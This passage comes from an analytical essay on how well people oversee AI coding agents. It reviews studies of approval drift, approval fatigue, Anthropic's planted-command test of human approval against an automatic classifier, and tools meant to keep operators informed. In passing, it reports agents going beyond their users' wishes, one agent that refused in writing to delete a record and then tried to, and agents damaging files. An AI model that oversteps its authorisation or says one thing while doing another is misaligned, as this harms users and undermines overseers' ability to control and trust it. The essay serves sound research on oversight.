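The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The rates are low because most reviews contained only comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

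The researchers consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserved more trust, been overwhelmed by a growing backlog, or fallen into the habit of approving without looking closely. The researchers favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They think reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

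That argument is weaker than it seems, because comments record the problems a reviewer raises, not how carefully she looks. If the share of changes that deserved approval rose from 30% to 37%, reviewers whose standards hadn't changed would approve more and find less to comment on. All the agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

The study did rule out one alternative explanation, that reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose.

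They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval and the calendar date hardly did, which seems to count against general improvement in agents as the explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as the date advances, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so it is very difficult to separate the two effects.

The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes the time a change waited for someone to open it, so reviewers may have spent more, less or the same amount of time reading.

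*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, weakens the case for habit. It confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small, a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers then looked for signs of carelessness in 10,104 comments, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the word choice was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for a change. Reviewers made fewer comments as they gained experience, but the comments didn't get shorter or decline on any of the four measures.

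A computer model did detect changes in individual reviewers' writing. It could tell whether a group of comments came from the later half of someone's reviews 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". But a reviewer's style could change because they moved to a different project, rather than because they became less careful. The researchers suggest that the cleanest test would be to count the defects found after reviewers approved the code. If reviewers had become careless, that number should rise along with their approvals.

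### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims that "oversight degrades the overseer," which is a stronger claim than any of these studies can support alone. It extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to people who oversee AI agents, and applies it to their attention and critical judgement as well as their knowledge of the work.

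The paper also raises the risk of a feedback loop, but doesn't measure it. Companies train models partly on how users respond to them. If tired operators approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward smooth writing over sound planning, which makes later plans easier to approve without thinking. This could happen even if no company intended it.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. First, search engine users judge results, whereas agent users authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding, which is harder to keep track of. Second, people already report that their attention and thinking suffer, and a study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. Third, agents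 are changing too fast for people to catch up, and some improvements in reasoning have made models more likely to invent tools or misuse them.

The first reply is the best. The second is weak because people judge their own attention poorly and an essay writer isn't overseeing an agent. The third is only partly convincing because better agents also make fewer mistakes of many other kinds.

A better answer to the objection is that people need feedback to adapt. Someone who follows a bad search result usually finds out within seconds. A developer whose program crashes also learns quickly, and may well become a better judge of agents. But the operator of the file agent might not discover that the tax records are gone until an auditor asks for them years later, and by then she may have supervised hundreds of similar jobs in the same way. So people seem likely to adapt only to faults that soon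 become obvious.

The paper's slogan also combines two claims. There is fairly good reason to think that people lose skills they stop using, but that loss comes from *delegating* work, and overseeing the work might even slow it. One of the developers on Reddit occasionally rewrote a risky piece of code by hand "to keep the map in my head", and others read agents' code for the same purpose. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence, but the interviews don't settle the matter. They aren't independent support either, because Passi co-wrote the interview study, the laboratory fieldwork and the position paper.

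An experiment could test whether delegating code to agents erodes developers' skill, and whether overseeing the agents erodes it further. Researchers would randomly assign similar developers to write code by hand, delegate it and review the results, or delegate it and have somebody else review the results. After six months, all three groups would search the same unfamiliar program for planted faults. If delegation erodes skill, both groups that delegated should find fewer faults than the group that kept writing code. If overseeing agents erodes it further, the developers who reviewed the results should find the fewest.

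## Human approval compared with automatic screening

In 2026 Anthropic arranged a simpler test in which 1,053 people reviewed a coding agent's actions one at a time. Each person was shown one planted command that was plainly dangerous. The people blocked 143 of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 937.

Anthropic published the result in August along with a change to Claude Code. Until then, the agent asked for approval by default before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. From 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans started in "auto mode", in which a second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks these actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on any plan, though users can still switch to manual approval.

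The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

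### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic suspects many users approve actions by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The difference between the approval rates for commands and plans is more suggestive but still ambiguous. A developer may reject a plan just because she prefers another design, but she has usually agreed to the work before the agent asks to run an individual command.

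A plan also gives the user more to judge than a raw command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 paper on approval designs, notes that the most common prompts show only a raw command on one line, the least informative format in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (a few reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the script could contain anything, and rereading the prompt wouldn't show what it does.

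Approval fatigue is a different problem. People who have answered many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. Their repeated approvals may reflect habit or hurry rather than growing trust in the agent.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who reported no such knowledge (70% against 43%), and the difference remained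 after accounting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action, but 21% often gave it when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so users saw no approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval.

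### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

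Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these two and the totals.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

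The bottom-left part of the table matters more than the headline percentages of 13.6% and 89%. People caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

A human second check might still help despite this result. The testers were answering every prompt, and someone who had to judge only a few doubtful commands might examine each one more carefully.

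Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue and with older research on vigilance, but fatigue explains few of the misses. Had testers kept up their early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Rest breaks would not have made manual approval reliable, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

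Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command, which makes the size of the fatigue effect less certain.

The classifier is unlikely to have scored well simply by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. However, the August article gives no false-alarm rate for the version used in the planted-command test.

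### How far the result carries

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and gains when customers can leave it running, but the gap is so wide that modest bias in the design would hardly erase it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

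The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the testers' score. They may have been less careful because they had no files of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

The choice of command probably helped the classifier. The classifier compares actions with the user's request, and a dangerous command swapped into an unrelated prompt has no connection with that request. Real mistakes tend to arise from the task itself. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

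In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's history. A careful user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant, while the classifier has to guess. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand.

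Human approval and automatic screening would both do little to protect the tax records in the file task, because the operator would see deleting them as the work she asked for, and the classifier would label it the same way.

Human approval looks much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these. Thirty of the 34 people in this group allowed one fairly harmless action, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%.

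The 13.6% figure is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language, and no programming to do in between. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these conditions explains the different results.

In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed some actions automatically and asked the participant about the others. It flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people approved 46% of them anyway. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the day's tasks required. Claude Code's auto mode takes roughly this approach and blocks first. This keeps more of the classifier's protection than asking a person about each flagged action, but it sometimes obstructs useful work.

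### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at actual use in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These rates cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The comparison across all sessions therefore depends on how often the system flags each kind, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode looks worse whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6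 times as often as manual ones, which could happen if they run longer and contain more actions.

Users also chose their own mode, and anyone who followed the company's advice used manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does more damage. Some users in "manual" sessions may have set rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules, so some of its advantage may come from that change rather than from the classifier's judgement. I put far less weight on these percentages than on the planted-command test.

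### Giving up an appearance of control

The planted-command test suggests that an operator who answers every prompt has little more than the appearance of control. She can refuse but seldom does when it matters. The prompts may even do harm, since answering each one can make her think she has checked something.

Yan's results support this. Participants reported high control in every version of the experiment, including one in which they wrote standing rules for the assistant and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask for approval. They approved 24 of the 56 requests it made for kinds of action they had earlier said it should never take.

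A classifier that blocks most dangerous commands is a better check than human approval, which rarely worked. The operator can also spend the time saved reviewing plans, which people evidently do read and sometimes reject. Many users had bypassed the approval prompts, so their realistic alternative to a classifier was no check at all.

### Moving further from the task

But approval prompts also give operators a chance to learn what the agent is doing, for example that it is working in the finance folder. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had to consent to each decision recovered better from a failure than people who had no part in the decisions. Nobody has shown that approving prompts by reflex brings the same benefit, but operators lose this chance to follow the agent's work if the prompts are removed.

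Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at another company is pleased that employees no longer have to spend hours monitoring agents. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they may not be typical, but they describe people who are out of the loop.

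Such an operator may return only because the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, and then has to judge unfamiliar commands without having followed the work. The agent can at least wait for an answer, unlike an aircraft in flight. A dangerous action that the classifier allows is worse, because the operator isn't alerted to it.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog's account of one user's report, describes such a case from July 2026. Claude Code was clearing temporary files for a heritage archive in Bengaluru when a faulty command began deleting far more. The classifier had let the command run, and then twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop it. The user shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. If this second-hand account is accurate, it supports both sides. The command looked harmless, so the user might well have approved it if prompted.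 But he was also the one who limited the damage, which he could do only because he was awake and at the keyboard.

The UK AI Security Institute also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so a classifier that works on today's agents may not work as well on later ones.

### What the test can decide

The two arguments concern different moments. One is about blocking an action before it runs, and the other is about noticing and repairing the damage afterwards:

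harm prevented = actions blocked + (actions allowed × share caught in time afterwards)

Anthropic's test comes close to showing that automatic screening protects better than manual approval against plainly dangerous commands. Even if operators in auto mode never caught anything the classifier allowed, people using manual approval would do as well only if they caught 794 of the 910 commands they approved, or 87%, before any harm was done. That is unlikely, because such commands can finish in seconds. More autonomy might lead an agent to attempt dangerous commands more often, but it would have to attempt almost eight times as many for the same number to get through as under manual approval.

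The result is different for faults that look like ordinary work. Suppose that people and the classifier each block five out of 100 deletions like those of the tax records. If operators who answer prompts go on to catch 40% of the remaining 95, 43 losses are prevented in all. If operators in auto mode catch 20%, the total is 24. The totals would be reversed if operators in auto mode had the higher catch rate, perhaps because people freed from prompts review the results more thoroughly.

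Those percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The testers only had to accept or refuse a command. The vendor didn't ask them what the agent was doing, what it would do next, or how they would undo a mistake. It also had no comparison group working in auto mode to ask the same questions.

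## Tests of ways to keep operators informed

An operator who no longer answers approval prompts needs another way to follow what the agent is doing. Suppose the file agent displays a message before it starts on each folder, such as "Next: finance/2021, 1,800 files". The messages might make her feel more in control, because the agent starts no folder without notifying her. They might improve her understanding, so that she can correctly say what the agent will do next. They might also help her catch the loss of the tax records, but only if the folder's name reminds her that the company has to keep them.

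A remedy can achieve any one of these without the others, and experiments usually measure only one or two of them.

### Announcing the next action

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants supervised an automated aircraft system and received messages telling them what it was about to do. The researchers expected the messages to help because automation separates people from the results of actions, and people feel more control over events they can anticipate. The messages improved participants' acceptance of the system, their sense of control and their performance.

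The gain in performance suggests that the messages did more than comfort people. But people can get better at supervising a working system without getting better at noticing its failures. The messages may also have made people feel more in control without giving them more control. In Wegner's mirror experiment, people felt more control over hands they couldn't influence when they heard an instruction before each movement.

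In a stricter test, the system would sometimes announce a mistaken action, or announce one action and carry out another, and researchers would count how often people stepped in. The second fault matters for AI agents because one that Yu and colleagues tested refused in writing to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it.

Explanations of a system's choices can affect the feeling of control too. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) had people make decisions with an automated system, and varied its reliability and how easy its choices were to understand. People felt the most control with the system that was easiest to understand. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system more than they should. People seldom study the details, the explanation may be wrong, and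 reading it first can sway them before they have formed their own opinion.

Telling operators where good results come from may not correct an inflated feeling of control. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which a computer's help improved people's results and made them feel more in control. The feeling stayed high even when people knew that the computer was responsible.

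Announcements also take attention. In Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume of conference papers, Brian Hilburn describes an experiment with working air traffic controllers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. In two of its conditions, simulated aircraft chose their own routes, but only in one did they notify the controller before manoeuvring.

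Hilburn's team measured the controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort. The measurements suggested that advance notice made the work slightly easier, mainly in light traffic, though this was only a trend. In heavy traffic, however, the controllers reported less workload when the aircraft gave no notice. Perhaps they had less to read, or worried less about conflicts they didn't know were coming. An operator who feels relieved after switching off an agent's messages may not be supervising it any better.

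### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a version of this with the same kind of cockpit tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation again handled the engine gauges while participants did the other tasks by hand, this time for three half-hour sessions.

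In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. A comparison group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that used it detected significantly more. The first group's improvement can't be a result of selecting people who happened to start badly, because everyone in that group took manual control.

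The researchers counted the failures that people caught, which is better evidence than a rise in people's confidence, but the count doesn't show why they caught more. Handling the gauges may have refreshed their memory of normal readings, or just reminded them that the gauges mattered. Adding a group that spent the ten minutes answering questions about the gauges, without controlling anything, would help distinguish these explanations.

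The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because only about 40 minutes remained after the manual period. If the benefit disappeared after those 40 minutes, an operator would have to work by hand for ten minutes in every 50, or 20% of the time. If it lasted for an eight-hour shift, ten minutes would be about 2% of the time. Many employers would accept 2% but not 20%.

A later study, *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013), found that returning people to manual control halfway through did not significantly change how many automation failures they detected. Four groups returned to manual control, each using either an old or a new version of the simulation software on one of two kinds of screen, while a fifth group never did. With only 60 participants and one comparison group, the study could have missed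 a modest benefit. Monitoring did differ between the two versions of the software, so results from such a task may not carry over unchanged to a different display.

Timing probably matters as well. In the same conference volume, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn argue that automation should hand tasks back to operators during quiet periods and offer extra help during busy ones. They call systems that do the reverse "clumsy automation". For example, a pilot who suddenly had to manage the engines during a difficult landing might monitor everything else less well.

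The operator of the file agent could take back part of the job by sorting some of the files herself. Which files she gets makes a large difference. If she takes over one folder, she will come across the tax records only if it is the finance folder. Suppose instead that she sorts 50 files chosen at random, and that 2% of all the files are tax records. Her chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

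She would still have to recognise it as a file the company must keep. But she would be deciding what to do with it herself, which is more likely to make her think about the rule than watching the file's name scroll past.

### A map of the program

Most coding agents report their work as a long sequence of messages in a chat window. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) added a map of the program beside the chat. Each box on the map stands for something the software does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. Boxes blink while the agent works on the files behind them, and the boxes it has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request. The developer can also click a box and describe a change for the agent to make there.

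The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the full tool and eight to use the same tool without the map. Fifteen of the 16 used AI coding tools several times a day. Each developer did three 15-minute tasks in which an agent added features to an existing program, each task building on the last. Afterwards they answered questions about how the program worked and could look through the project while answering.

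On the main test of understanding, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The researchers also compared every developer in one group with every developer in the other, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = (pairs in which the map user scored higher − pairs in which the other developer did) / all pairs

With eight people in each group, pairing everyone in one group with everyone in the other gives 64 pairs. The result was +0.03, meaning that map users did better in only two more pairs than they did worse. But the plausible range ran from −0.49 to +0.53, so such a small study can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

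The low scores in both groups may matter more than the difference between them. All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, yet the typical developer earned well under half the points on questions about features that an agent had just built at her request. The questions may have been hard, but working code clearly did not show that the developer understood it.

The map may have changed what people learned. Its users had a median score of 7.5 out of 18 on how parts of the program related to one another, compared with 4.0 for developers without it, but they did worse at saying exactly where things were in the code (0.5 against 2.0 out of 5). Both differences are uncertain. The clearest result was that developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users took 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues think the map helped people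 carry their understanding from one task to the next, which is plausible, although the main test didn't show it.

The map users trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 18 for the other group. They also rated the work as slightly more mentally demanding. Lower trust would be an improvement if the agent had made mistakes that the other group overlooked, but the researchers planted no mistakes, so we can't tell whether it was.

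The activity log is less encouraging. On nine of the 19 occasions when the map identified the parts affected by the agent's changes, developers looked at one of those parts before their next request. They sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person sent the other four from the map. All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They might be more careful with their own work. When asked about a personal project, four said they wouldn't accept such changes, and the other four said they would do so only after checks or when little was at stake.

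The study didn't compare how much control the two groups felt. One map user felt most in control when the map highlighted the part the agent was working on, while another felt most in control in the chat.

Operators might pay more attention to more selective displays. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on tools that complete a programmer's code. Programmers made faster and better-aimed corrections when the tool highlighted the words they would probably need to change, but not when it highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. For the file agent, this suggests marking the deletions most likely to be mistakes, such as those in folders with legal retention rules, rather than everything the agent rates as unusual.

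### An agent that learns when to ask

After surveying developers, Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent meant to save users' attention by adjusting how often it asks for approval. It estimates how much scrutiny a proposed change needs from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how the developer has responded to similar changes. Depending on the estimate, Hedwig makes the change silently, makes it and adds a line to a summary, or stops to ask for approval. Developers can also set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output.

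The researchers evaluated Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it each developer's past decisions, then had it carry out two small tasks with 11 changes in all. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written rules describing the same preferences. A language model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to review.

| | Changes to review, according to the judge | Hedwig asked | Claude Code asked |
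|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | 4 | 6 times, covering all 4 | 2 times, covering 2 |
| Permissive developer | 0 | 4 times | 0 times |

Hedwig caught every change the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but it also asked that developer two unnecessary questions. It asked the permissive developer four unnecessary questions. The test demonstrates the approach, but with only four changes to catch, it is too small to measure how well Hedwig works. It also doesn't show whether a real developer would have found a fault when Hedwig stopped to ask.

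A more serious weakness is that the design learns from approvals. In the evaluation, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer questions if she approved at least 90% of the agent's actions. Claude Code users as a group approve more than that, possibly by reflex. An agent that treated reflexive approvals as a sign of trust would ask tired people less and less. Hedwig also considers failed tests and how carefully developers review changes, which should help, but only a trial with real users could show how much.

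People seem to like being consulted during a task. Shukla and colleagues cite a 48-person study in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end. That preference may not mean people would use the checkpoints, since people in the spreadsheet study also liked a plan mode but almost never used its controls.

### Planted errors, pauses and second channels

Mitchell and colleagues propose many further remedies for people who oversee AI agents. One is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the operator catches them. If she misses too many, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. The same method can test the agent. Someone deletes a file, asks the agent to summarise it, and checks whether it reports that it can't.

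Anthropic's planted-command test used this method to measure how well people supervise an agent. Nobody has shown that the method improves supervision, and Anthropic's test couldn't show this because each person saw only one planted command. The method might help because people who have missed one automation failure often catch more of the later ones, and a planted error could provide that first failure without harming anything.

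Planted errors give only a rough measure of one person's attention. If an operator catches 15 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planted errors could also make her hesitate to raise an alarm over a real one. If the agent gets two jobs in 100 wrong and her employer plants errors in another three, most of the faults she finds will be drills. The employer also has to make sure that a planted error can't do any damage if she misses it.

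Another proposal is to make the operator pause. She might have to write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" before approving a risky step. The question could help with the tax records, because that approval assumes nobody needs a file unopened for three years. A delay alone would give her time but no new information, and ten seconds on each of 100 approvals would add about 17 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest these ideas for AI agents without testing them, and cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on automation.

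An employer could also look for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This is surveillance of staff, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge people's performance. An operator who knows her reviews are being timed could also easily defeat the check by leaving each one open for a minute before she clicks.

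A channel that doesn't depend on the agent's own account avoids this problem because it checks the agent instead of the operator. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. Vibe-GUIDE's map is partly independent of the agent because a separate model redraws it from the changed code, but that model can also misdescribe the code. The file agent's operator could check the free disk space, but she wouldn't learn from it that the deleted files were tax records.

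### The evidence on each outcome

| Remedy | Feels more in control | Understands the agent's state better | Catches more failures | Tested with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages announcing the next action | Yes | Not shown | Not shown, though performance improved | No, with an aircraft supervision task |
| Ten minutes of manual control | Not shown | Not shown | Yes in one experiment, no clear benefit in another | No, with flight simulations |
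| Vibe-GUIDE's map | Not compared | No clear difference overall | Not tested | Yes, with 16 developers |
| Hedwig's adjustable autonomy | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Only with invented developers |
| Planted errors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested as a remedy | Only to measure how often people miss dangerous commands |
| Forced pauses | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Proposed |
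| Comparing summaries with logs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Proposed |

Of the remedies here, only a return to manual control has helped people catch more failures, and that evidence comes from cockpit simulations. Vibe-GUIDE's trial used a real AI agent and real developers but didn't measure how many faults the developers caught.

Researchers could fill that gap by planting faults in a trial like Vibe-GUIDE's, but they would need more people. If developers caught 40% of faults without the map and 60% with it, the researchers would need about 95 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 19 developers per group with five faults each. They would need more developers if some are much better than others at finding faults, because five results from the same person would then give less information than five from different people.
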